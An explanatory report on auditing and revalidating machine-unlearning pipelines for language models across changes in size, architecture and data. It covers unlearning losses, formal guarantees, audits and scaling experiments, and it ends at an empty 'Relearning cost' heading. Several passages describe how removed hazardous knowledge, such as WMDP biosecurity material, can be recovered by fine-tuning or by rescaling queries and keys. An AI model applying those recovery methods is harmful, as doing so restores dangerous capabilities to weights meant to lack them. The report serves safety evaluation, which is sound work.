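# Revalidating a certified unlearning pipeline after changes in model scale, architecture or training data

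## What a certified unlearning pipeline is and what revalidating it means

Machine unlearning is the removal of chosen information from a machine-learning model after training. A large language model learns from text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and what it learns is spread over billions of numerical parameters, or weights, so a fact can't be deleted from it like a row from a database. Developers instead train the model further, which is called fine-tuning, until it stops producing the unwanted material. An unlearning pipeline is the full documented procedure for doing this, covering the selection of data, the removal method, its settings, the rule for stopping and the checks afterwards. A certificate is a statement by an auditor or regulator that a pipeline, or one model that came out of it, meets a stated standard of removal. Such certificates are still more often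 proposed than issued, but a foreseeable difficulty is that the auditor tests the pipeline on one family of models and the developer then wants to use it on a model that is larger, has a different architecture or learned from different text.

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan et al., 2025) gives privacy, copyright and misuse as the main reasons for unlearning. A person may invoke the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law, a publisher may object to a model that recites its books, and a developer may not want its model to help anyone make a weapon. Misuse is the difficult case for an auditor because a privacy request usually names particular records, whereas knowledge of how to enhance a virus is scattered over many documents that can't be listed exactly.

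The data whose influence the developer wants to remove form the forget set, and the data on which the model should behave as before form the retain set. Ideally the result would match a model retrained from scratch on the retain set alone. Retraining a large model for every request costs too much, and outside auditors seldom have the training data, so developers approximate. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, write the usual objective as

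$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where θ stands for the weights and a loss is a quantity that training drives down. The forget loss falls as the model becomes less able to reproduce the forget set. The retain loss rises as the model drifts from its original behaviour on the retain set, and the retain weight λ sets the price of that drift.

### The standard methods

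Gradient ascent is the oldest and simplest choice of forget loss. It minimises the average of log π(y|x) over the forget set, where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to a text y after a prompt x. This reverses ordinary training, which raises that probability. Nothing in the formula limits how far the probability can fall. The updates stay about the same size even after the text has become very improbable, and the damage spreads to everything else the model can do. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call this "catastrophic collapse" in *Negative Preference Optimization*. They tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark in which researchers train a model on 200 invented author biographies and then try to remove some of them. When the task was to remove 1% of the authors, the forgetting score peaked at the sixth update and declined drastically after that.

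Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), compares the current probability of the forget text with its probability under the original model, π₀:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

This loss cannot go below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight that shrinks as forgetting proceeds. With β = 1, the weight starts at 1 and falls to about 0.18 when the probability has dropped to a tenth of its original value, and to about 0.02 at a hundredth. In the simplified setting of logistic regression, Zhang and colleagues proved that the model's parameters move away from their starting point linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

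SimNPO removes the original model from NPO's loss. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024), which proposed SimNPO, identifies a bias in NPO, in which the size of each update depends on the probability the original model assigned to that example. This probability varies with text length, among other things. SimNPO uses the average log-probability per token instead. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives the loss as −(2/β) times the average of log σ(−β·ℓ − γ), where ℓ is the per-token average, σ is the sigmoid function and γ is a margin.

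Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works inside the network. Each layer of a language model turns its input into a vector of numbers, the activation, and hands it to the next layer. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced the approach, at first under the name CUT and with a different target direction. The RMU loss, as Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, state it, is

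$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}} \lVert h(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}} \lVert h(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2$$

Here h(x) is the activation at one chosen layer, h₀(x) is its value in the original model, u is a fixed random direction, c is a scale and α is the retain weight. Training pushes the activation on forget-set text towards a meaningless vector, and the later layers then produce wrong or nonsensical answers. It also keeps the activation on retain-set text where it was.

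Data filtering avoids the problem by leaving the target material out of pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, scanned the training documents for terms from a blocklist on dual-use biology, sent those with two or more hits to a small classifier, and removed what it flagged. The filter used less than 1% as much computation as training. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter single tokens rather than whole documents, which removes less useful knowledge for the same effect. They note that most frontier developers already do some basic filtering. Filtering can't help with an existing model unless the developer is willing to pretrain it again. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data could also still use dangerous information supplied in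 the prompt, a weakness that unlearning shares to some degree.

### What a certificate would have to name

"We used RMU" is a poor description of a pipeline, because results depend heavily on choices that the name of the method leaves open.

The certificate should first identify the data. Li and colleagues built their biosecurity forget set from the research papers used to write their test questions. They also collected retain sets on neighbouring subjects, but instead used Wikitext, a general collection of Wikipedia articles, because their method worked better with it. As a result, the model lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security along with the hazardous material. The certificate should also identify the method, including the part of the network it alters. Li and colleagues computed their loss at a single layer and updated only that layer and the two before it.

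Settings matter at least as much. In the TOFU experiments of Zhang and colleagues, on a single 7-billion-parameter model with 10% of the authors to remove, raising the retain weight from 0 to 2 improved forgetting, but raising it to 5 worsened it. They set the weight to 5 for removing 50% of the authors and to 12 for 90%. RMU is similarly sensitive. Dang and colleagues found that its forget loss fails to converge where the length of the activation vector exceeds the scale c, which makes the method weak in middle and late layers. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, sets the scale in proportion to the original activation. A fixed value of c is therefore meaningful only relative to a particular model's activations, and a certificate that records only that value is not very informative. It would be better to record how the developer chooses the value, though the auditor would then be certifying a search,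 including any test data it uses.

The stopping rule is the part most easily left out. Zhang and colleagues report that the right moment to stop gradient ascent is "highly instance-dependent" and follows no discernible pattern. According to Di Gennaro and colleagues, developers generally train for a fixed budget, save several versions and choose among them. Their method instead ends training when the forgotten token is still clearly preferred over the likeliest alternatives at no more than a set fraction of positions in the forget set. Unlike a step count, a condition of this sort at least requires a new measurement on each new model.

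The last part to specify is the checks: which tests are used, what the pass marks are, and whether the developer had the test questions during unlearning. Li and colleagues assumed no access to their questions because they wanted to remove knowledge of a whole field, not just the answers to those questions.

### Certifying a procedure, testing a model, proving a bound

An auditor can test one finished model or certify the procedure that made it. A test is evidence about that model only, while a certificate would cover models that nobody has tested yet, which makes it both attractive and risky.

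*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that certification should apply only to the unlearning procedure. Each training step uses the average gradient over a small batch of examples, and different batches can give almost the same average. A developer could therefore rewrite the training log, replacing every batch that contained the deleted data with one that did not, and arrive at the same weights. If the same weights can come from training with or without the data, inspecting them cannot show which happened. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only claim a developer can make that outsiders can check is that it ran a particular algorithm correctly.

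This seems right for privacy. It has less force for misuse, where the question is what a user can get out of the model, whatever its history, and tests of the finished model bear directly on that. An auditor of hazardous knowledge needs both kinds of evidence. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) adds that evidence tied to the process, such as training records or cryptographic proofs, is most natural when the developer plans for it from the start, while a verifier who arrives later usually has no retrained model to compare with.

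Developers do not yet routinely produce much evidence of either sort. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) asked whether a provider holding both the original and the unlearned model could show which data it had removed from the change in answer probabilities. They scored eleven methods on this test and on forgetting, retained performance and whether outsiders could detect the deletion. No method passed all four tests. Even a clear pass on the first test would show only that the model's outputs had changed, not that the knowledge was gone.

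The research literature also uses the phrase "certified unlearning", and means something else by it: a mathematical bound, here called a formal guarantee. An algorithm offers (ε, δ)-certified unlearning if, for every set S of possible models,

$$\Pr[\text{unlearned model} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\text{retrained model} \in S] + \delta$$

and the same holds with the two models exchanged. With ε and δ near zero, an observer can hardly tell the unlearned model from one that never saw the forget set. The bound is a theorem, true under its assumptions. An auditor's certificate is a judgement on evidence, and a theorem may or may not be part of that evidence. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) connects the two by constructing an auditor that computes, from black-box access to the algorithms, a lower bound on the true ε. If that figure exceeds the ε the developer advertised, the guarantee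 is false. If it falls below, the guarantee has survived one attempt to refute it.

### Three measures

Residual knowledge is target knowledge that questions can still draw from the model. It is usually measured with WMDP, a set of 4,157 four-option questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons that Li and colleagues wrote as a stand-in for truly dangerous knowledge. Their early method cut the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions, where guessing scores 25%. Direct questions can miss a good deal of residual knowledge, because a removed fact may still follow from facts that remain, as one family relationship can follow from two others. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested four methods on four models for this problem, and no method removed most of what implied the target fact while keeping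 the rest of the model's knowledge largely intact.

Relearning cost is the amount of further training that brings removed knowledge back to a reference level. A model can fail every question even though the knowledge needed to answer remains in its weights. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of their unlearned models, found them barely better than chance, and took this as evidence that the knowledge could not be recovered. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, got a very different result with a stronger test. They split the removed facts into independent groups, retrained the unlearned model on four of them and tested it on the fifth. Since the facts in one group do not reveal those in another, any recovery on the fifth group must come from knowledge still in the weights. For facts from pretraining,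 the retrained models regained at least 88% of the original accuracy with every method tested, including RMU. Guessing on multiple-choice questions would keep this ratio well above zero, but not near 88%. Deeb and Roger also warn that tests on facts taught by fine-tuning, as in TOFU, may make unlearning look more robust than it is.

The number of training steps a model needs to relearn forgotten content has to be compared with a baseline. As Deeb and Roger point out, the count alone does not show whether the model is recovering old knowledge or learning it anew. The best baseline is a model that never had the knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) makes this comparison explicit, since harmless fine-tuning data should not restore the forgotten content in a model retrained without it but often does in an unlearned one. Models trained on filtered data come close to this baseline. Those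 of O'Brien and colleagues resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, whereas most earlier safeguards failed within several hundred steps.

Retained utility is how well the model still does everything else. Researchers commonly measure it with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and sometimes with MT-Bench, which scores conversation. In the experiment above, Zephyr-7B fell from 58.5% to 57.0% on MMLU. The loss of virology knowledge was not visible in that average, so a certificate ought to report subjects close to the forgotten material separately. The basic setup has changed little, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses the WMDP corpora as its forget set, Wikitext as its retain set and MMLU for utility.

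### Validation and its range

Validating a process means producing documented evidence that it reliably gives the required result under stated conditions. The terms come from manufacturing, where drug makers validate a process in three stages, from design to routine production. Revalidation means producing new evidence when the process changes or when someone wants to use it under new conditions. For an unlearning pipeline, the conditions include the model itself. The pipeline's validated range is the set of model sizes, architectures and training data for which there is direct evidence that it works.

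That range is usually narrow. Tiwary and colleagues ran their TOFU tests on Llama 3 models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is a wide range for the field. It is reasonable to expect similar results for a 5-billion-parameter model of the same family, but a 70-billion-parameter model is well outside the tested range. Changes in architecture and training data are harder to judge, because they have no natural scale that places one model between two others. An auditor also cannot make up for a narrow range by running more tests of the same kind. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which models each inspection as a hypothesis test that can err, notes that the errors of tests on the same model may be correlated, so each extra test adds less information.

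For any model outside the validated range, then, the certificate is an inference from other models. The inference holds if the new model shares whatever made the pipeline work on the tested family. A larger model may have activations that outgrow a fixed scale c, a different architecture may store the knowledge outside the layers that the pipeline alters, and other training data may contain the target knowledge in forms that the forget set does not cover. Proof and experiment are needed to establish how often these problems occur and which changes cause them.

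## Formal guarantees and which of their terms change with the model

A theorem holds wherever its assumptions hold, so a formal guarantee should carry over to a changed model better than any test result. How well it carries over depends on which of its terms describe the algorithm and which describe the model.

The (ε, δ) definition compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. Both are random because training involves chance and the developer adds noise. Any test on the finished weights is at most e^ε times as likely to give a particular result for the unlearned model as for the retrained one, apart from a small probability δ. The factor e^ε is 1.65 at ε = 0.5 and about 22,000 at ε = 10, where the guarantee has little practical value.

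### From linear models to neural networks

*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) introduced the definition for the removal of a single record. The definition must hold for every training set and every record in it, which makes it a property of the removal procedure. The paper also explains why bringing the weights close to those of the retrained model isn't enough. A linear model may have a weight that is non-zero only if a certain record was in the training data, so a tiny leftover value reveals that the record was used as surely as a large one does, unless noise masks it.

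Their mechanism works for linear classifiers with a convex loss. Such a loss has a single valley and, once the developer adds a penalty on large weights, exactly one lowest point. Deleting a record moves that point. A single Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss, lands near the new one, and the slope that remains there measures the error. It is at most

$$\frac{4\gamma C^2}{\lambda^2 (n-1)}$$

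where C bounds the gradient from any one record, γ bounds how fast the curvature changes, λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of records. Guo and colleagues hide this error behind a random term that they add to the loss during the original training, so a developer can't apply the method to a model trained without it.

For logistic regression on inputs of length at most 1, C is 1 and γ is 1/4 whatever the data, so recomputing the error bound for a new model requires only its n and λ. The bound also grows in proportion to the number of records removed one at a time, and with the square of the number removed in one batch. Guo and colleagues keep a running total of the bound and retrain from scratch when it exceeds a budget set by the noise. In a scene-classification task with a million images, accepting a fall in accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3% allowed more than 10,000 removals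 before retraining.

Neural network losses are not convex, and for several years this was the main obstacle to formal guarantees. According to *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026), a 2021 Newton-step method needed less noise than standard privacy techniques in some regimes but also required a limit on how fast the curvature can change. *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) still required strong convexity, meaning that the loss curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) explains that this assumption ensures there is one minimum to aim for. It also suggests that the proofs could extend to a non-convex loss if deleting the data left the minimum in the same valley and the loss were strongly convex within that valley. Nobody has verified these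 conditions for transformers, the architecture of nearly all large language models.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, dropped the convexity assumption by changing the training. They keep the weight vector within a fixed length R throughout, add a constant λ to the curvature, take the Newton step and then add noise. The distance between their result and the retrained model is at most

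$$\frac{2R\,(MR+\lambda)}{\lambda+\lambda_{\min}}$$

where M limits how fast the curvature changes and λ_min is the smallest curvature in any direction at the trained weights. The number of deleted records does not appear. M and λ_min, however, belong to the particular network, and λ must exceed the largest curvature, so the developer has to establish all of them again for every new model. The bound is also weak. In a neural network the loss normally curves downwards in some directions, which makes λ_min negative, and the expression then exceeds 2R. But two weight vectors of length at most R can never be more than 2R apart, so in the worst case the Newton step gains nothing over leaving the model alone and adding noise.

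Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, removed the terms that belong to the network. They shrink the trained weight vector to length C₀ if it is longer, then fine-tune on the retain set, clipping each gradient to length C₁ and adding Gaussian noise at every step. After T steps at learning rate γ (a new use of the letter), without a penalty on large weights, the result satisfies the definition if the noise variance is

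$$\sigma^2 = \frac{9\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 T}\,(C_0 + C_1\gamma T)^2$$

The developer chooses every quantity in this formula. The proof does not assume convexity, smoothness or a particular training algorithm for the original model, and it does not depend on the size of the forget set. It therefore applies to a model of any size or architecture, provided the developer has the retain set and uses plain stochastic gradient descent for the unlearning stage.

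This generality depends partly on how Koloskova and colleagues define unlearning. Their definition requires only that some reference procedure, which never sees the forget set, produces nearly the same distribution of models. Their reference is the unlearning procedure itself, applied to a retrained model. Both the original and the retrained model go through the same clipping and noise, so a procedure that replaced every model with random numbers would satisfy the definition perfectly. The guarantee can therefore carry over to a new model even if the unlearned model is no longer useful.

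### What the noise does to a larger model

The standard Gaussian mechanism shows where size comes in. If the model before noise is at most a distance Δ (the sensitivity) from the retrained one, then, as Zhang, Dong and colleagues state the rule, it is enough to add to every weight independent noise with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$$

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is about 9.7Δ, and that multiplier is the same for every model. The length of the noise vector is about σ√d for a model with d weights, or roughly 870,000Δ for 8 billion weights and 2.7 million Δ for 80 billion. The noise vector therefore becomes about 3.2 times as long when the number of weights grows tenfold, even if the sensitivity Δ stays the same.

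The sensitivity Δ may change with the model. When the developer clips the model's weight vector to norm C₀ and adds noise, Δ is 2C₀. A larger model usually has a weight vector with a larger norm, so keeping the old C₀ shrinks the weights by a larger factor, while raising C₀ requires more noise on each weight for the same guarantee. A pipeline that records C₀ as a fixed number has the same defect as an RMU recipe with a fixed scale, because a value chosen for one model may not suit another.

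The noise damages utility because it grows with √d, where d is the number of weights, while clipping holds the useful part of each update to a fixed length. Koloskova and colleagues tested their method on networks of about 4,000 and 20,000 weights, and on a three-layer head on a frozen ResNet-18. On the 20,000-weight network, the noise drove accuracy almost to zero, but fine-tuning restored it, and the model reached 50% accuracy in 23 passes over the data, against 30 for retraining. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, ran the same method on ViT-Tiny, a small image classifier. Accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover in 300 further steps of ordinary fine-tuning. An 8-billion-weight language model has 400,000 times as many weights as the 20,000-weight network and, at equal sensitivity, would have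 about 630 times the total noise. Koloskova and colleagues list this growth among the limits of their approach.

Dolgova and Stich argue that if an unlearning guarantee holds from any starting point, the method can't both ensure good performance and be faster than retraining. Suppose that noisy fine-tuning turns a trained model into a good unlearned one in far fewer steps than retraining would take. Because the guarantee also covers random weights, the same few steps from random weights must produce a model that is almost as likely to be good. That would be a faster way of retraining, which contradicts the assumption that retraining takes far more steps. The argument applies to any method with such a guarantee, provided the number of steps is fixed in advance. This is rather discouraging for an auditor, because covering every starting point lets the guarantee carry over to any model but also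 prevents a method that performs well from being faster than retraining.

Their remedy gives up some of that generality by replacing the clipping radius with an estimate of the actual distance between the trained and retrained models, which is usually much smaller than the worst case. They also divide the weights into blocks and add noise to one block at a time, although the privacy losses of the blocks add up. These changes avoided most of the collapse on the image benchmarks MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, the certificate now depends on a distance specific to one model and one training set, and the direct way to measure it is to retrain the model, which unlearning was meant to avoid.

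| Method | Carries over to any model | Must be established for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Gradient and curvature limits, for logistic regression on inputs of length at most 1 | Convex loss; noise added in the original training; penalty strength; number of records; deletions so far |
| Zhang, Dong and colleagues | Noise formula; independence from the number of deletions | Length limit kept during training; largest and smallest curvature; rate of change of curvature |
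| Koloskova and colleagues | The whole guarantee, once the settings are fixed | Clipping radii suited to the model; utility after the noise |
| Dolgova and Stich | Noise analysis for each block | Distance between the trained and retrained models; utility after the noise |

All four methods rely on a definition of unlearning that covers only listed records, a limitation that matters more for misuse than for privacy. If a developer deletes 1,000 papers on a virus but the retain set still contains textbooks that cover the same ground, the retrained model will still contain that knowledge, and so will an unlearned model that matches it perfectly. Koloskova and colleagues distinguish removing records from removing topics and place the latter outside their framework.

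### A bound on exact reproduction

Di Gennaro and colleagues offer a different kind of guarantee, which needs no comparison with a retrained model. It limits the chance that a language model will recite a particular passage. Take a prompt and a continuation of T tokens, and feed the model the true text up to each position. The restricted probability of the true next token is its share when it competes only with the model's k likeliest alternatives. Leaving out the rest of the vocabulary can only increase that share, so if the restricted probability is at most ρ, the ordinary probability is too. The probability of the whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each position. If at least a share 1−α of the positions meet the condition, then

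$$\pi(y \mid x) \le \rho^{\lceil (1-\alpha)T \rceil}$$

since the remaining factors are at most 1. With ρ = 0.5, α = 0.1 and T = 50, the exponent is 45 and the bound is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

The inequality follows from arithmetic and holds for any model that predicts one token at a time. A developer has to measure whether the condition holds on each new model and, strictly, on each passage. The stopping rule of Di Gennaro and colleagues, which they tried on several sizes of one model family, only averages the violations over a random 8 to 16 passages from the forget set. With ten passages and α = 0.1, the average would meet the target, and training could stop, if nine passages had no violations and the tenth violated the condition at every position. The model might still recite the tenth passage word for word.

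The bound is also much weaker for short texts. For a five-token answer, such as a name, the same settings give 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A model at that limit would produce the name at least once in 100 attempts with a probability of about 96%. A bound on one wording after one prompt also does not cover paraphrases, as Di Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge. On a benchmark made from the Harry Potter books, their method cut a verbatim recall score from 99.7 to 0.9, but a score for answering questions about the content fell only from 47.1 to 30.9. A model retrained without the books scored 30.3 on the questions, so this is a good result for a copyright claim. It would not be a good result for weapons knowledge, because an attacker does not need the original wording.

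### Whether certifying the algorithm is enough

Thudi and colleagues argue that training with or without the deleted data can produce identical weights, which seems to settle the matter in favour of certifying procedures. They also apply this argument to formal guarantees. A proof about an algorithm is of no use to an outsider who can't tell whether the developer ran that algorithm, so a certificate needs both a procedure with the right properties and auditable evidence that the developer ran it. Because a developer can forge training logs, they suggest verifiable computation, in which a cryptographic proof accompanies a program's result.

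If such a proof existed and an auditor accepted it, it would establish that the algorithm ran as written. The guarantee could still be false, because the theorem's assumptions may fail on the model in question. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* tests a method that takes a Newton-type step and adds noise, with a proof for convex losses. On a small image network, where the loss is not convex, the audit found with 95% confidence that ε was at least 142.5, higher than for any of the methods without a guarantee. On a small text model, the same method's lower bound was only 4.18. For plain gradient ascent, the bound ranged from 0.17 on the text model to 79.5 or more on the image network. The audit used different settings for the two models, which affect the largest value it can detect, so the gap is probably not all due to the models. Still, the text results alone would have been a poor guide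 to how the procedure behaves on other models.

The audit is less informative when a method passes. The clipping method of Koloskova and colleagues, whose assumptions did hold, produced lower bounds near zero even when the experimenters loosened the nominal ε to 100,000. Either the true ε is far below the nominal one or the audit is too weak to detect it. For the methods without guarantees, the audit also took 50 rounds of training and unlearning to calibrate and 10 more to evaluate, which is infeasible for a large language model.

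The premise that only algorithms are auditable is also disputed. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) agrees that definitions based on a retrained model generally can't be audited, but proposes replacing the retrained model with a condition that outputs be statistically independent of the information to be removed. An auditor can test this condition on the finished model, and together with a limit on lost utility it implies the usual approximate guarantee. Thudi and colleagues are right that weights do not reveal their history, but a certificate for the procedure still requires checks on the model, as the Newton-type method shows.

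### Zero information and fast recovery

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that having no information left about the target does not guarantee that a model will be slow to relearn it when an attacker who has the weights trains it further. They measure information as mutual information, which is zero when two quantities are statistically independent.

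Their counterexample is a model with one weight, a. The input x is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the correct answer is x itself, and the model outputs a·x. The developer releases it with a = 0, so the output is always zero and carries no information about the answer. The squared-error loss is ½(a−1)², its gradient at zero is −1, and one gradient step of size 1 gives a = 1, which makes every answer correct. Data filtering can produce the same release if the developer starts with a = 0 and never trains on the harmful examples. So no formula based only on a release's information content can guarantee that recovery needs more than one step. The released model still has an input feature that suits the task, and large pretrained models have many general features of this kind.

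Rosati and colleagues also changed how quickly real models relearn without changing their behaviour. Transformers decide which earlier tokens to use by multiplying two sets of numbers, queries and keys. Multiplying all the queries by 8 and dividing all the keys by 8 leaves every product the same, so the model's outputs don't change, but gradient descent then updates the weights differently. They did this to the 6.9-billion-parameter filtered model of O'Brien and colleagues and trained it on WMDP biology questions for 293 updates. The filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the training questions as released and 69.3% after rescaling, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model. On held-out questions, the corresponding figures were 45.3%, 54.0% and 60.0%. In a single run on a very small unlearned language model, rescaling by 32 cut the number of training steps needed for recovery from 280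 to 25.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the tamper resistance reported by O'Brien and colleagues is an artefact of weight scaling, which goes further than their evidence. The attack was short and used three random seeds, and the rescaled model remained six points behind on held-out questions, although the spread between seeds was about as large. Their mathematical result is secure but narrower in scope, as they state themselves. It limits what one can certify from information content alone, and filtering or unlearning may still slow an attacker down.

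A valid (ε, δ) guarantee limits relearning, but only relative to its reference. Any attack on the released weights is a further computation on them, so the inequality also covers the attack's outcome. If a given attack succeeds within 100 steps on 10% of reference models, then at ε = 0.5 it succeeds on at most about 16.5% of unlearned ones, plus δ. But the reference may itself relearn quickly, as the one-weight model does, and its speed depends on the features it learned from the rest of the training data. An auditor therefore has to measure again how many steps relearning takes on each new model, and should try rescalings of the weights that need little compute before trusting the measurement.

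## Experiments that vary only the size of the model

The first change an auditor will have to judge is probably in model size. Developers often release a model in several sizes, and testing a pipeline on the smallest costs far less than on the largest.

Few experiments change size alone. A larger model usually has more and wider layers. Some researchers train every size on the same data, which leaves the larger models with spare capacity. Others give larger models more text, because the most compute-efficient amount of training text grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. "Larger" therefore doesn't mean quite the same thing in every study.

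### Residual knowledge

Di Gennaro and colleagues used four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open family of language models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on all of TOFU's invented author biographies, then unlearned 10% of the authors, once with SimNPO and once with their own method. They asked about the removed authors in the original wording and in paraphrase. They scored the answers with ROUGE, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. To each score they fitted a power law,

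$$s(N) = k\,N^{a}$$

where N is the number of parameters in billions. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope a. If a is 0, size makes no difference, and if a is 0.3, each doubling of the model raises the score by 23%.

Before unlearning, the exponent a was 0.269 for the original questions and 0.111 for the paraphrases, so across the 14-fold range of sizes the first score roughly doubles and the second rises by about a third. After unlearning, size made almost no difference to either score, with exponents between −0.041 and 0.019. On the fitted curves for the original questions, the score at 0.5 and 7 billion parameters is 0.38 at both sizes for SimNPO, and 0.39 and 0.41 for the other method. Utility, TOFU's combined score for what the model should still know, rose with size with an exponent of about 0.15, which is an increase from 0.42 to 0.62 on the SimNPO curve.

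This is encouraging for an auditor who has tested only the small models, but ROUGE scores depend on phrasing as well as facts. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer is "The author's name is Hina Ameen" and the unlearned model's answer is "The full name is Aahan Ameerah". The name is wrong, but three of the six words match. A model with no knowledge of the author may therefore still score near 0.4. In a separate experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained without the forget set scored 0.40.

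The Qwen2.5 models also differed before they were fine-tuned on the biographies, scoring 0.20 on the original questions at 0.5 billion parameters and 0.43 at 7 billion. After unlearning, the largest model scored about the same as it had before fine-tuning, while the smallest scored twice its earlier score. Some of that excess must be answer style learned in fine-tuning, but measuring how much would require a model of each size trained only on the retain set. Equal scores across sizes are therefore weak evidence that the models retain equal knowledge of the biographies.

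The flat result may also be partly due to the stopping rule in their own method. Training ends when a model meets a fixed condition on the forget set, so models of different sizes should finish with similar results even if the larger ones needed more training. SimNPO has no such rule and gave an equally flat result, which is better evidence that size itself mattered little. The rise in utility is harder to interpret. Larger models had memorised more of the benchmark before unlearning, so their higher utility afterwards doesn't show that unlearning did them less harm.

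Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, found the opposite with LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about images. They invented 20 people, created varied pictures of each, and wrote questions about details such as the person's job, email address or medical condition. They fine-tuned the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions on this material, then tried five methods of removing a fifth of it. They measured exact matches, counting only answers that contained the private detail itself. NPO removed the most at both sizes. On questions that name the person, the 7-billion-parameter model still gave 21.8% of the details targeted for removal after NPO, and the 13-billion-parameter model gave 36.1%. The larger model also gave more of them after each of the other four methods, by 2.5 to 13 percentage points.

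Kwon and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to unlearn. Their figures are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the same amount of training changes a larger model less. Both models received five passes over the data at the same learning rate. The larger one forgot less, but it also lost less of what it was supposed to keep. After NPO, it answered 63.0% of the questions about the retained people, against 50.5% for the smaller model. It had also memorised more at the start, with 96.4% exact matches against 91.5%.

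Measured from those starting points, NPO removed about 1.7 points of target knowledge from the smaller model for every point of retained knowledge lost, and about 1.8 from the larger. These ratios are rough because the starting scores cover the whole data set. Plain gradient ascent also had a higher ratio on the larger model, but two of the other methods, including gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set, had a higher ratio on the smaller. A conclusive comparison would require training the larger model until it had lost as much retained knowledge as the smaller, then comparing how much knowledge of the forget set remained in each.

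An auditor may not need to know the cause. If the certified pipeline specifies five passes at a set learning rate, moving it from 7 to 13 billion parameters left 14 points more of the private details in place. A pipeline that trains until it meets a condition might have avoided this, which may partly explain why the two studies disagree.

In the same experiment, Kwon and colleagues also measured exposure, which ranks the true answer among all the answers of its type in the data set by how probable the model finds each one. Exposure is 100 if the true answer comes first and 0 if it comes last, and a random ranking would average 50. After NPO, exposure on the same questions was 52.2 for the smaller model and 50.0 for the larger. By this measure the larger model had kept slightly less of the target knowledge, although it had kept much more by exact match.

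The results of the two tests can diverge systematically as models grow. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, generated 10,000 fictitious people with a short biography of each, and derived 60,000 questions and answers, such as where a person was born or worked. They trained GPT-2 models, an older and simpler design, from scratch at 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters. They trained each model on all the biographies but on the questions and answers for only half the people. The models still scored about 80% on questions about the other half, so they had learned to extract facts from the biographies.

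Krishnan and colleagues then unlearned one attribute at a time, using only question-and-answer pairs as the forget set. They tested each model by asking the question and by having it continue a biography cut off just before the attribute. They expected the biography score to be at least as high as the question score, since a model that can't complete the biography should not be able to answer the question.

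Larger models were better at suppressing the answers but kept more of the biographies. Under gradient ascent, the gap between the two scores, averaged over four attributes and three random seeds, widened with size, and SimNPO showed a similar trend. The largest model would therefore do best on a test made only of questions, while the smallest would do best on biography completion. Refusal training, which teaches the model to reply "I don't know", did even worse, because biography completion never fell below 98%.

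These models are tiny and were trained only on data about invented people. Krishnan and colleagues also unlearned real facts from OLMo-7B, but only at that size. The forget set for the tiny models contained none of the biographies, so a pipeline that included them might have done better at every size. But developers rarely know every form in which a fact appeared in the training data. If unlearning in larger models is more closely confined to the form used for unlearning, gaps in the forget set do more harm as the model grows.

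### Relearning cost

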